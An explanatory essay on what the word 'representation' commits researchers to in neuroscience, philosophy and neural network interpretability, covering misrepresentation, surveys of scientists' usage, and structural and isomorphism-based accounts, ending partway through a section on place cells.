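# What the word "representation" commits researchers to in cognitive science and neural network interpretability

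## What does it mean to say that one thing represents another?

A representation is a state or structure that stands for something, as maps, photographs, road signs and sentences do. Cognitive scientists also use the word for states inside brains, and computer scientists use it for states inside neural networks, the kind of program behind today's image classifiers and chatbots. In *Intro to the Symposium*, an overview of recent philosophical papers on the subject, Sprevak and Fallon point out that people understand the word through the everyday cases, and that problems arise when they apply assumptions about maps and signs to brains and AI systems. A map is still the easiest example for learning the vocabulary, as long as one checks which assumptions also hold for brains and networks.

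In a printed street map of a city, the paper and ink lines are the vehicle, the physical item that does the representing. The content is what the map presents as being so, for instance that Mill Street runs through to the river. The target is the city itself, which we check the map against to judge whether it is right. Philosophers like having a separate word for the vehicle because they often want to discuss the physical item before deciding what, if anything, it is about. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) accordingly uses "vehicle" for any potential carrier of content.

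Now suppose the map shows Mill Street reaching the river, when in fact the street stops at a railway wall. The map misrepresents the city, and it can do so only because the line for Mill Street already has content. A coffee stain of the same length in the same place would not be wrong about anything, since it stands for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires every theory of the subject to treat inaccurate representations as misrepresentations that are still representations. Martínez sets the same condition for mental representations, and adds that the relation has a direction, so the map can represent the city without the city representing the map.

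Separating a representation's target from its content helps explain error. If someone uses a perfect map of Lyon to get around Marseille, nothing printed on the map is false of Lyon. The mistake is applying it to the wrong city. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, makes the point with an imaginary chess program. To check a line of play in an endgame, the program needs a grid recording where the pieces would stand a few moves later. It builds a grid for a slightly different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so it rejects the move. The grid is the vehicle, the stalemate position is the content, and the position that would really have arisen is the target. Cummins concludes that whatever fixes the target must be independent of whatever fixes the content. If either one determined the other, the two would always match and error would be impossible.

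The same terms apply to the brain. Some cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects, fire much faster when the animal sees a face. The firing is the vehicle, the target is whatever is in front of the animal, and most people would say the content is "there is a face here". A cartographer chose what the lines on the map mean and may have printed a key, but there is no key for the neuron, so researchers have to infer its content, usually from what makes it fire.

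That inference can go wrong. People see faces in electric outlets and pieces of fruit. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed pictures of such objects to eight macaques while recording from small groups of cells. Groups that preferred real faces also preferred the face-like objects to similar objects with no illusory face. Yet human ratings of how face-like each picture looked explained at most about 2 percent of the variation in the cells' responses. Cutting the pictures into quarters and shuffling them made it much harder for people to see a face but did not eliminate the cells' preference, most of which came from the quarters that contained the "eyes".

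Whether such a cell misrepresents an outlet as a face depends on the content we assign to its response. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, describe illusory faces as a natural error of the face-detection system, which is correct if the content is "face". If the content is closer to "small round eye-like part", the response is accurate. If the content is "face or face-like outlet", the cell never errs, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. The recordings are compatible with all three readings. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, make error possible again by asking what the activity is for. If the task is to find other people, a face response to an outlet is a failure. This seems right, but the answer then depends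 on the choice of task, which, as they acknowledge, the scientist has to assume.

### Layers and activations

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in steps called layers. A picture goes in as numbers. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, uses a photograph of a cat in a hat, which comes to about 1.5 million pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels. A unit in the first layer takes a small patch of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and, typically, replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a unit has weight 1 on one pixel and weight −1 on the pixel to its right. It gives 150 when the two values are 200 and 50, and 0 when both are 200, so it yields a large number at one sort of vertical edge and nothing on a plain wall. The next layer does similar arithmetic on the first layer's results, and so on up to the last layer, which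 produces a probability for every category on the network's list. (For the cat in the hat, a leading network of 2014 gave 19 percent to "Siamese cat" and 10 percent to "bath towel".)

Training sets the weights by comparing the network's output with the correct label over a great many pictures and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the units compute for a given input, vary from picture to picture. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, such as (0, 2.7, 0.4, …), which may have thousands of entries. These entries can also serve as the coordinates of a point, so that pictures with similar vectors lie close together. Language models work in broadly the same way, after first converting each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers.

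The activation vector, or some part or pattern within it, is the candidate vehicle. Poldrack describes a network that learned to sort photographs, including ones of dogs and cats, and seems to have developed units that respond to dog faces, floppy ears and furry legs. For the unit responding to floppy ears, a plausible content is "floppy ears here", and the target is the pictured animal. Poldrack warns that such phrases are only rough names for what the numbers do. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, call both the ears and the unit a "feature". The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* proposes using the words "vehicle" and "content" to clear up this ambiguity.

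Researchers disagree about whether a classifier can misrepresent anything. Changes to a picture of a panda that are too slight for a person to notice can make a network answer "gibbon". Poldrack considers this plainly an error, because the network is known to have been built to label pictures correctly and its training minimised wrong labels. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, consider a network that labels a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". They deny that it made any mistake from its own perspective, because it responded to wrinkles that were there. On their account, a state is supposed to indicate something only if the system itself could, at least in principle, find out that it was wrong, as a person who takes a rope for a snake can by looking again. The two views judge similar behaviour by different standards. Training supplies a standard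 by which the output can be wrong, but it is less clear that it gives the units in the middle of the network any particular content, since the labels concern only the final answer.

### Four strengths of the word

Researchers can share all of this vocabulary and still mean different things when they say that a state represents something. The weakest meaning is that the state correlates with that thing. Baker and colleagues give the example of heart rate, which in this sense represents a person's excitement. Claims of this kind are easy to test and useful, but the definition is very permissive. Correlation is symmetric, so causes represent their effects just as effects represent their causes. A state can also correlate with many things at once. A cell in the early visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects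 and bits of texture, so it represents all of them. The definition also doesn't allow a state to represent something wrongly. Someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although the states of their visual system carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's.

A stronger claim is that the state carries information that something could read out. This depends partly on the information's format. Signals leaving the retina contain what is needed to tell one object from another, but in a tangled form. A simple decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the signals with a threshold, cannot identify the object from them, but it can from signals in the inferotemporal cortex. The stages in between rearrange the information about the object without adding any. Whether information can be read out also always depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues compare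 the retina to an encrypted file, which can be read only by someone with the key. The claim doesn't imply that anything in the system reads the information. People can learn a tree's age from its rings, but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them.

Many philosophers therefore reserve the word for a state that the system uses as a stand-in for the thing. Evidence of such use comes from interfering with the state. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, a patch of human cortex that responds strongly to faces, makes people see face-like images, and Baker and colleagues report that damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Such findings show that the activity has effects, but they do not quite establish that it acts as a stand-in, because a state can have effects without representing anything. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya imagine a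 row of dominoes. The fall of the second tile indicates that the first has fallen and brings down the third, yet it would be odd to say that it represents the first tile to the third. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, makes the same objection to much of neuroscience. He argues that a state that responds faithfully to a stimulus and passes the effect along is a relay, and that calling it a representation explains nothing further. What more a state must do is contested, but most answers depend on whether the consumer, the later process that uses the state to produce the system's output, treats the state as a guide to something else.

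The most demanding claim is that the system has a model it can use when the thing represented is absent, as a traveller can use a map to plan a walk through Lyon before leaving home. Ramsey thinks talk of inner representation is justified in theories on which the brain solves a problem by running a model whose parts stand in for parts of the world. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) reports relevant evidence from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, an area critical to visual recognition, while patients looked at objects and later while they imagined some of them. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons became active again, with responses similar to those during viewing, and the researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from the activity. The states therefore occur without the object, but recording alone cannot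 show whether the patients relied on those neurons to imagine it. Poldrack describes work in which researchers instead triggered the activity themselves, using light to switch on chosen cells in the visual cortex of mice. The mice behaved as though they had seen something that was not there. The activity clearly had its usual effect on behaviour, though it was triggered by a laser and not by the animal's own thinking.

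Each of these claims demands more than the one before, but a state can meet a more demanding claim without meeting all the less demanding ones. For example, a person's state when imagining a unicorn may pass the most demanding test, even though there are no unicorns for it to correlate with.

Engineers use the word in their own way, and newcomers to the machine learning literature will meet this use first. In computer science, a representation is traditionally a format for stored information, as when 1000 is the binary representation of the number 8. By extension, any internal encoding of data is a representation of that data. Baker and colleagues state the rule in its most general form, that any function of the data counts unless it gives the same result for every input. "The network's representation of the image" then just means the activation vector in some layer, and every working network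 has one, trained or untrained. Engineers are mainly interested in which encodings make a task easier. This use is close to bare correlation, but the thing represented is the input, a grid of pixels, rather than the dog that the pixels depict. A paper can move from "representation of the image" to "representation of a dog" within a paragraph, but the existence of an activation vector establishes only the first.

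Many people suspect that the word "representation" implies two further features, both of which the street map has. First, the map shares structure with the city, since places that are close together on paper are close together on the ground. Neuroscientists sometimes describe the brain this way. Poldrack calls patterns of neural activity "structurally isomorphic" with the world, using the term more loosely than mathematicians, for whom an isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that preserves relations in both directions. Second, the map refers to something outside itself, a particular city that would exist without it. Neither feature is obviously essential. A salt shaker can stand for Madagascar if the diners agree that it does, despite little or no resemblance, and physicists once built models of the ether, which does not exist. But in these cases people decide what stands for what, and nobody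 does that for a neuron or an activation vector. The examples therefore leave open whether such a state must share the structure of what it represents, and whether there must be something outside the system for it to refer to.

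## Do scientists agree on what they mean by the word?

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, described brain experiments to researchers and asked whether the word "representation" fitted the results, a method linguists call elicitation. They did not ask for a definition, because people can use a word competently without being able to define it. They sent more than 14,000 emails and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it. After excluding some respondents, including those who failed a check question, they kept 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers for the analysis, most of them in the United States.

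The experiments followed a familiar design in which volunteers look at pictures of faces and houses while researchers record from a part of the brain that responds to faces. Survey participants rated six descriptions of the brain's response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Two were causal (the brain responds to the stimulus, or processes it). One was that the activity carries information about the stimulus, and three were that it represents the stimulus, identifies it or is about it. Philosophers call these last three intentional because they treat the activity as standing for something.

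An overwhelming majority in each discipline agreed that cognition involves representations, but they were much less sure about particular cases. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information", but their average answer to "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps.

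Each of four studies looked at a different factor that might matter. In the first, it made no detectable difference whether the recording came from a single neuron or a whole brain area. In the second, psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, though even then they remained unsure. Among neuroscientists this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the third, some participants also learned that the area belonged to a larger network, which gave its activity a function, but this had no detectable effect on "represents". In the fourth, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less reluctant to say so. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would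 treat all six descriptions alike and would be willing to speak of misrepresentation. They were wrong on both counts. (None of the four studies varied whether the activity shared any structure with the faces.)

### Is the concept confused?

The philosophers Favela and Machery (2022), in *The Untenable Status Quo*, an early version of their paper, called scientists' use of the concept unclear and confused. The published article suggests more tentatively that the concept is imprecise. Their later summary for a philosophy blog, *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, returns to the stronger words and explains them. By "unclear" they mean that scientists who call something a representation commit themselves to very little about its scale, causes or function. By "confused" they mean that scientists don't distinguish representations, which can be wrong, from natural signs such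 as smoke, which carries information about a fire but cannot misrepresent it.

A neutral answer could come from someone who isn't sure what the word means, or from someone who knows but wants more evidence. The pattern of answers helps a little to distinguish these. Neuroscientists who use "represents" for mere correlation should have agreed that the activity represents faces, because the description made the correlation plain. Hearing about the network should have made neuroscientists more willing to use the word if they reserve it for states that the brain uses. Neither happened on average, so it is unlikely that most neuroscientists share one of these definitions.

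The third study was a rather weak test, though. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, points out that a few lines of instructions can blur the difference between what a brain area does within a network and what it is for. He suggests comparing a small network found in one species with a large, evolutionarily old one, which scientists would more readily assume helped animals survive. Also, an area's membership in a network doesn't show that the network relies on the area's activity.

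The answers about error are even harder to interpret. One reader of the blog suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area is doing before they describe its response as a mistake. Favela and Machery conceded that their data cannot exclude this. But they replied that the fusiform face area is well known for its role in processing faces, and asked why participants were so hesitant when the published literature freely says that it represents faces. In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) mentions that participants may have been hesitant because philosophers were asking the questions and scientists know how particular philosophers are about this word.

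The people who almost unanimously answered "yes" may still disagree about the role representations play in a theory. Inman Harvey, another commenter on the blog, observed that some people treat representations as something a theory has to explain, while others treat them as something familiar that they can use to explain other things. Both groups would say that cognition involves representations.

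Richmond's main objection is that even if scientists don't know which brain activity counts as a representation, they should reform or abandon the concept only if its purpose were to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Scientific concepts have other uses. Engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid, and asking them whether it is one wouldn't reveal how the concept helps them. Richmond recommends experiments like those of the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and colleagues on the concept of function, which test what people can predict or generalise once they have a functional description. A similar study could give some neuroscientists a representational description of a brain area and others a causal one, then compare their predictions.

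This seems to me a good reply to the argument for abolition, but the comparison with traffic is imperfect. Traffic engineers know that cars are not a fluid, whereas most of the people surveyed affirmed that cognition involves representations. In some disputes, researchers also need to decide what counts as a representation. Favela and Machery describe one about brain areas for movement and perception, which become active when people use certain concepts. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concepts, and others consider it a side effect. Favela and Machery doubt that the two sides can resolve this without being clearer about what a representation is. An experiment could still show whether disrupting those areas impairs people's use of the concepts, which would settle much of the question whatever one called the activity.

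### What the critics want

Favela and Machery later restated their case in a philosophy journal, with responses from the philosophers Frances Egan and Rosa Cao and the neurologist and neuroscientist John Krakauer. All five then discussed the issue on a podcast, and Middlebrooks (2025) published the transcript as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* They disagreed about what to do with the word, but largely agreed that what neuroscientists call a representation is often just activity that carries information about something, and that this does not explain how a person can think about an absent friend.

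Favela would "just get rid of this term altogether". He worries that mental vocabulary makes the public and funding bodies think of AI systems as minds, and objects to "hallucinating" and "creative" for the same reason. Machery used to favour reforming such concepts but now doubts that this works, because scientists tend to ignore a philosopher's definition or drift away from it. He is more interested in why an imprecise concept is so successful. "Gene" may be a precedent, since its looseness perhaps lets molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other. But Machery thinks the looseness of "representation" isn't harmless, because the word steers researchers towards some kinds of explanation and away from others.

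Krakauer wants to keep the word for mental representations, the capacities for thinking and planning that Alzheimer's disease destroys, and to stop applying it to information in neurons. He points out that physiologists rarely say that a sensor in a muscle represents the muscle's position. If they find the same sort of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, during a task that involves thinking, they call it a representation. Machery noted that one could check this by analysing the texts of papers. (Krakauer and Ramsey also argue, according to Sprevak and Fallon, that "causal mediator" would often do equally well.)

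Cao would let each field keep its own use, including the engineers' broad one. In systems neuroscience, she says, the word often means the current pattern or "shape" of neural activity. The harm comes when someone switches meanings, as when a philosopher reads that there are neural representations and concludes that science has vindicated talk of thoughts and beliefs. Krakauer replied that students already find the shared word confusing.

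Egan, who holds that people always attribute content for practical purposes, denies that neuroscientists are confused. On her view, they mean something causal or informational, and they use representational language to connect it with the ability they want to explain, such as picking up a cup. Machery objected that participants in the survey accepted "represents" less readily than "responds to", which they should not have done if "represents" simply meant something causal. Krakauer answered that the questionnaire may have made scientists notice a distinction that they ignore in their daily work. The survey results don't show who is right, because they record what scientists say when asked, not how they write.

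Machery warned that everyone in the discussion was sceptical of neural representations in some way. Many philosophers and neuroscientists believe that one can match the steps in a psychological account, for example of reading, to particular events in the brain.

### Sorting the uses

In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen researchers, including Cao and Krakauer, propose to catalogue the ways scientists use "representation" without favouring any particular theory. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) attribute inconsistent terminology and measures to the lack of a common framework, and offer a core set of dimensions for describing representations.

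Baker, Lansdell and Kording had earlier distinguished three aspects of representation: neural activity correlates with the thing represented, it affects behaviour, and that behaviour serves a purpose (*Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, 2022). The cross-field paper by Baker and colleagues, of which Richmond is also an author, sorts existing usage by three of the meanings already introduced: information, usable information and information that is used. It does not rank them, since each suits a different kind of research. It also distinguishes useful information from information in a usable format. A rat may have information about the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format, but that information is useful only if the rat is looking for a place to climb out.

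On this view, many disagreements about what the brain represents are about which sense of the word researchers are using. In one common experiment, a monkey judges the overall direction in which a field of dots is moving. Several parts of its nervous system may carry usable information about the motion of single dots or clusters. Interfering with a visual area called MT changes the monkey's judgement, while interfering with some of the others may have no effect. Two researchers could agree about every measurement and still disagree about which states represent motion, because one counts any state that carries usable information and the other counts only those that affect the judgement.

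At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues explained the three senses to visitors at their poster, then asked which sense they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they relied on in publications. The answers varied widely. Some visitors had a more demanding sense in mind than the one they relied on in publications, but nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests another reason for the neutral answers in Favela and Machery's survey, where participants may have been thinking of use but had seen little more than a correlation.

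Baker and colleagues advise computer scientists to accept that "representation" has several senses and to say which one they mean, which is sensible advice for neuroscientists too. They note that a neuroscientist may show only a correlation and call it a representation, which readers often take to imply that later brain areas use the information. Stating the intended sense would make clear that nobody had shown this yet.

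Usage in AI may differ more deeply. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept used in AI differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and scientific modelling in what content a representation has, whether it can misrepresent and how it is used. This fits the engineers' broad use, under which an activation vector counts as a representation even if it cannot be wrong and later layers ignore it. It fits interpretability research less well. Baker and colleagues report that interpretability researchers increasingly intervene on a network's internal states to see how its outputs change, which is also how neuroscientists test for use. AI therefore probably has no single concept to compare with the others. Favela and Machery's survey can't show whether usage in AI differs, because they stopped recruiting computer scientists partway through.

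### Should the word stay vague?

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think it is too early to demand a precise definition. They tie the concept to the goal of explaining how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that these cells represent light, since only the response to light has a conventional place in explanations of vision. For most abilities, nobody knows yet what the explanation will look like. It might involve single neurons, whole networks or patterns that unfold over time, and terms such as "working memory" are themselves imprecise. A strict definition now could rule out the right answer. Others have defended vague concepts because they help different fields cooperate.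 Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa make the more modest claim that neuroscience has to tolerate this vagueness for research to continue. They do reject talk of representation that serves only to advance a career.

A reader of their summary raised two objections. The first was that scientists who cannot say what a successful explanation would look like may not recognise one when they find it. This seems too strong, since researchers can often tell that an explanation has improved without knowing its final form, for instance when it predicts which injuries will impair face recognition. The second was that "representation" brings meaning into a science of causes. On this view the word is a category error, and no number of experiments could make the concept clearer or reveal what a neuron's activity is about. But the objection holds only if nothing about a state's causes, effects or history could determine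 its content, which many philosophers dispute.

I think a simpler problem with the argument is that not knowing how the brain produces memory justifies keeping several theories open, but not using the same word for different findings. A neuroscientist can already write that some activity correlates with faces, that a simple decoder can identify faces from it, or that disrupting it impairs face recognition. None of these statements requires a theory of the mind or rules one out.

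## Must a representation share the structure of what it represents?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that brain states share structure with the world, as a street map does with its city, and they often call this match an isomorphism. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) reports that early nineteenth-century writers used the word for elements that form crystals of the same or a similar shape. Mathematicians later adopted it and gave it an exact meaning.

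Their definition uses two sets, one with a relation R among its members and the other with a relation S. An isomorphism is a rule f that pairs the members of the first set one-to-one with the members of the second, leaving none unpaired, so that R holds between a and b if and only if S holds between f(a) and f(b). A homomorphism is more permissive, because it may send several members of the first set to the same member of the second and has to preserve the relation in one direction only: if R holds between a and b, then S holds between f(a) and f(b).

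Whether two sets are isomorphic depends on which relations matter. Isaac's example is the whole numbers and the fractions. They can be paired one to one with none left over, so they match as collections. But no pairing preserves their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3.

### Four towns and four rooms

Suppose that four towns lie along a straight road, at 0, 3, 5 and 9 km from its start, and that a delivery robot has an internal state for each town, with values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The pairing preserves order, since towns further along the road have greater values. It also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between towns. The first gap is one and a half times the second, both in distance (3 km against 2 km) and in value (0.3 against 0.2). But the pairing doesn't preserve every relation. The town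 at 9 km is three times as far from the start as the town at 3 km, while its value is only two and a half times as great (1.0 against 0.4).

A cruder robot might have only two states, 0 for the first two towns and 1 for the other two. This mapping is a homomorphism for the relation "no further along than", because whenever one town is no further along than another, its value is no greater. But nobody could recover the order of the first two towns from their values. Measuring instruments often work like this. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, imagines a thermometer whose column moves in steps of one centimetre between 0 and 100. The column has 101 possible heights but must represent far more temperatures, so the two sets can't be isomorphic. Maley therefore considers isomorphism too strong a requirement and prefers homomorphism, which allows for an instrument's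 limited resolution.

Now take four rooms at 15, 18, 20 and 24 °C.

| Town (km from start) | Internal value | Room (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 24 |

The values fit the rooms exactly as well as they fit the towns. Greater values go with warmer rooms, and the differences between values are proportional to the differences in temperature. Adding decimal places to the values wouldn't help, because there could always be rooms whose temperatures matched those too. If the robot's states represent the towns and not the rooms, something besides shared structure must make them do so.

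### Is shared structure necessary?

The best reason to think so is that people can use a map to reason about the place it shows. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, points out that someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe matches each dot to a city and also reads the distances and connections between the cities off those between the dots. Philosophers call this surrogate reasoning: working on a stand-in and applying the results to the real thing. The robot can also do this. It finds the distance between two towns by subtracting one value from the other and multiplying by ten, even if it has never driven between them.

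In a definition that Maley quotes, Chris Swoyer requires the relations among the parts of a structural representation to mirror those among the parts of the thing represented. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel applied a similar idea to brains. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* explains that he requires the things represented and the states that represent them to stand in corresponding relations. Some, including Cummins, go further and hold that structural similarity gives a state its content. On that view, the grid in his chess program is about a stalemate because its entries are arranged as the pieces in that stalemate would be.

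Words and arbitrary codes can represent things without sharing their structure. The word "Lyon" is not laid out like the city, and it isn't shorter than the word "Marseille" because Lyon is the smaller city. For an arbitrary code, suppose the robot's values for the four towns, in order along the road, are 0.6, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.4. Each value still picks out one town. The robot can no longer find distances by subtraction, but it can look them up if it has a table of all six. The table takes more storage as towns are added, since a hundred towns would need 4,950 distances where a hundred well-chosen values would do. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, describe a general result of this kind by Stephen Mann. A set of states can carry more information when its organisation counts than when it doesn't, but some unorganised set can always carry just as much. Mann suggests looking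 instead at whether structure makes a problem easier to compute.

The table does contain the structure of the road in one sense, as a defender might reply, because the robot's answers to questions about distance match the distances. But the same is true of anything that gets the answers right, whatever its method. Shared structure in this sense is a consequence of being correct, and it doesn't explain how the states for the individual towns represent them.

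Another objection is that a map can get a city's layout wrong and still be a map of that city, so it doesn't have to match the city to represent it. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, attributes this objection to the philosopher Mauricio Suárez. Some philosophers respond that "represents" is a success word, like "proves", and that a bad enough map doesn't represent the city at all. But this rules out misrepresentation, which most theories of representation try to explain.

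A better response separates a representation's content, which is what it presents as being so, from its target, which is the thing we judge it against. The map that wrongly shows Mill Street running through to the river has the structure of a possible city, and that city is its content. So structure may still determine a map's content, even when the map is wrong. But this response gives up the claim that a representation must share the structure of its target. It also needs something other than structure to explain why a bad map of Lyon has Lyon as its target.

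Suárez concludes that similarity and isomorphism are neither necessary nor sufficient for representation, though they are among the means by which a model can represent well. On his account, a model is a representation because it is directed at a target and allows competent users to draw conclusions about that target. Suárez was writing about scientific models, and Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, argues that this account doesn't extend to brains. Scientists decide what their diagrams stand for, whereas a pattern of neural activity represents something for later processes in the same brain, which have no access to such a convention. Astobiza thinks these processes often need a structural correspondence to calculate quickly and reliably. This is plausible for navigation, but not every process needs one. A cell that sets off an escape response when a predator is near can do its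 job without any internal structure that matches the scene.

### Is it enough?

If a map is isomorphic to a city, the city is also isomorphic to the map, but it doesn't represent the map. Two copies of the map are also isomorphic to each other, though neither represents the other. Homomorphism need not be symmetric, but that doesn't help in cases like these, where the match is one-to-one. For this reason, according to Ruyant, hardly anyone holds that similarity alone is sufficient for representation. Some say that similarity makes a thing a potential representation, which becomes an actual one when a person or mechanism uses the similarity.

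Potential representations are everywhere. Maley has a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office that presumably warms and cools with the air, so its temperatures match the room's about as well as a thermometer's readings do, but the statue doesn't represent them. Maley concludes that finding a homomorphism can identify candidates for representation, but that we need other grounds to decide whether a candidate is a representation.

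In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a mathematical objection that makes the difficulty worse. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that our knowledge of the external world is purely structural, a claim that Demopoulos and Friedman place at the heart of the book. Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Structure was also a central idea in other fields at the time. Sprevak and Fallon report that the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta links current talk of structural representation in neuroscience and AI to structuralist movements in early twentieth-century mathematics, physics and philosophy. In psychology, Max Wertheimer and Wolfgang Köhler used the term "isomorphism", and Luchins and Luchins compare what each meant by it in *Isomorphism in Gestalt Theory*.

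To see why, we can pair the four towns, ordered by "further along than", with any four other things, such as a spoon, the Moon, a song and a shoe, in that order. We then say that one of these things "outranks" another exactly when its town is further along than the other's. The shoe outranks the song, the song outranks the Moon, and the Moon outranks the spoon. This definition guarantees that the pairing is an isomorphism. The same construction works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members, because mathematically a relation is just the set of pairs it holds between. If we knew only that the world's parts had a certain structure under some relation or other, we would know only how many parts there were.

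*Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) applies Newman's objection to the claim that a mathematical model, such as one from special relativity, represents the world. If the claim means only that the world has the model's structure under some relations, then physics has been reduced to "counting", as the logician Roy Cook joked, because the claim constrains only how many things the world contains.

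Newman's construction also affects the argument about whether a representation must share the structure of what it represents. The scrambled code for the towns is isomorphic to the road under the relation "comes later in the list 0.6, 0.1, 1.0, 0.4". If made-up relations like this one count, every code with a different state for each thing meets the requirement, so the requirement rules out very little. If only relations such as "greater than" count, the requirement rules out more, but the scrambled code is a counterexample to it.

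*Structural Representation Again* (2013) sketches the usual answer to Newman, which is to specify the relations. The robot's values then represent the towns with respect to "greater than" among the values and "further along than" on the road, and nobody may substitute "outranks". Philosophers disagree about what justifies the choice of relations. Russell admitted the force of the criticism in a letter to Newman, and suggested that we may perceive certain relations directly and so know more about them than their structure. David Lewis, answering a similar later argument by Hilary Putnam, held that some relations are objectively more natural than others.

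Isaac thinks the relations need no such special status. Researchers decide what kinds of relation to consider before they look for a match, and there must be some reason to expect one, such as a mechanism that produces it. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel knew that nerve pathways led from a cat's eye to its primary visual cortex, but they didn't know which features of a scene the cells there responded to. They showed the cats spots of light, dark spots and other images without success. Then a slide pushed too far into the projector sent a line moving across the screen, and a cell fired. They could not invent a feature to suit the cell's activity, because they were limited to features of the scene that could affect the cell through the eye.

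This answers Newman's objection but doesn't solve the other problems. "Warmer than" is as legitimate a relation as "further along than", so the four rooms still fit the robot's values. A mechanism that produces the match isn't sufficient for representation either. Heat flowing from the air makes the statue's temperature vary regularly with the room's, but the statue doesn't represent the room's temperature.

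### Structure that a system uses

Many philosophers therefore add a condition about use. Artiga describes Nicholas Shea's version, which starts with a set of vehicles with a relation V and a set of things in the world with a relation H. The sets correspond structurally if some function maps the vehicles onto the things so that V holds between two vehicles if and only if H holds between the things they map to. The function may map two vehicles to the same thing, so this is a little weaker than isomorphism. A structural representation also requires that the correspondence help explain how the system succeeds at some task.

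It matters what "help to explain" means. Artiga describes a cricket with a cell that switches on when a hunting bat emits ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of background noise. The cell's two states then correspond to the two sounds, and a relation between the states corresponds to a relation between the sounds. The cricket escapes bats because the states match the sounds. Critics such as Alex Morgan conclude that simple detectors are structural representations, which would defeat the purpose of a concept meant to exclude them.

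Artiga replies that the cricket uses each state, but not the relation between them. It flees when the cell is on, and nothing in the cricket depends on the cell's firing exactly 50 times faster. A map reader does use the relations between dots, so requiring the system to use the relation as well as the individual states excludes the cricket's detector and keeps the map. Shea's definition of structural representation, which Maley quotes, requires the relation between the vehicles to represent a relation between the things they represent. In the robot, the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 would have to represent a distance of 2 km. *Predication as Structural Representation* notes that Gallistel's definition does not require the relation between the states to have content of its own.

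One could test for this in the robot by scrambling the values and correcting every instruction that refers to a particular town. If the robot uses the values only as labels, for instance to decide where to unload a parcel, it will work as before. If it subtracts them to estimate distances, it will make mistakes. With the scrambled values from earlier, the first two towns have 0.6 and 0.1, so it will estimate a distance of 5 km instead of 3. Use also explains why the robot's states represent the road and not the reverse, which isomorphism cannot, because the road is not used in this way in any task concerned with the robot's states. Use helps with the rooms as well, if the states are there to guide deliveries and not to control heating, though that depends on how functions fix content.

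The correspondence can be partial. The map of the London Underground distorts distances but preserves the order of stations and the connections between lines, which is what passengers need. Facchin, who is sceptical about structural representations in the brain, agrees in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that such distortions can be useful. Shea's account requires that the system's chances of success depend on how good the match is.

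### Place cells

The hippocampus of a rat contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In Facchin's description, a place cell tends to activate other cells whose places are near its own. The relation "tends to activate" among the cells thus corresponds to the relation "is near" among the places. The cells could lie anywhere in the tissue as long as they had the same connections, so neighbouring cells need not stand for neighbouring places as dots on a paper map do.

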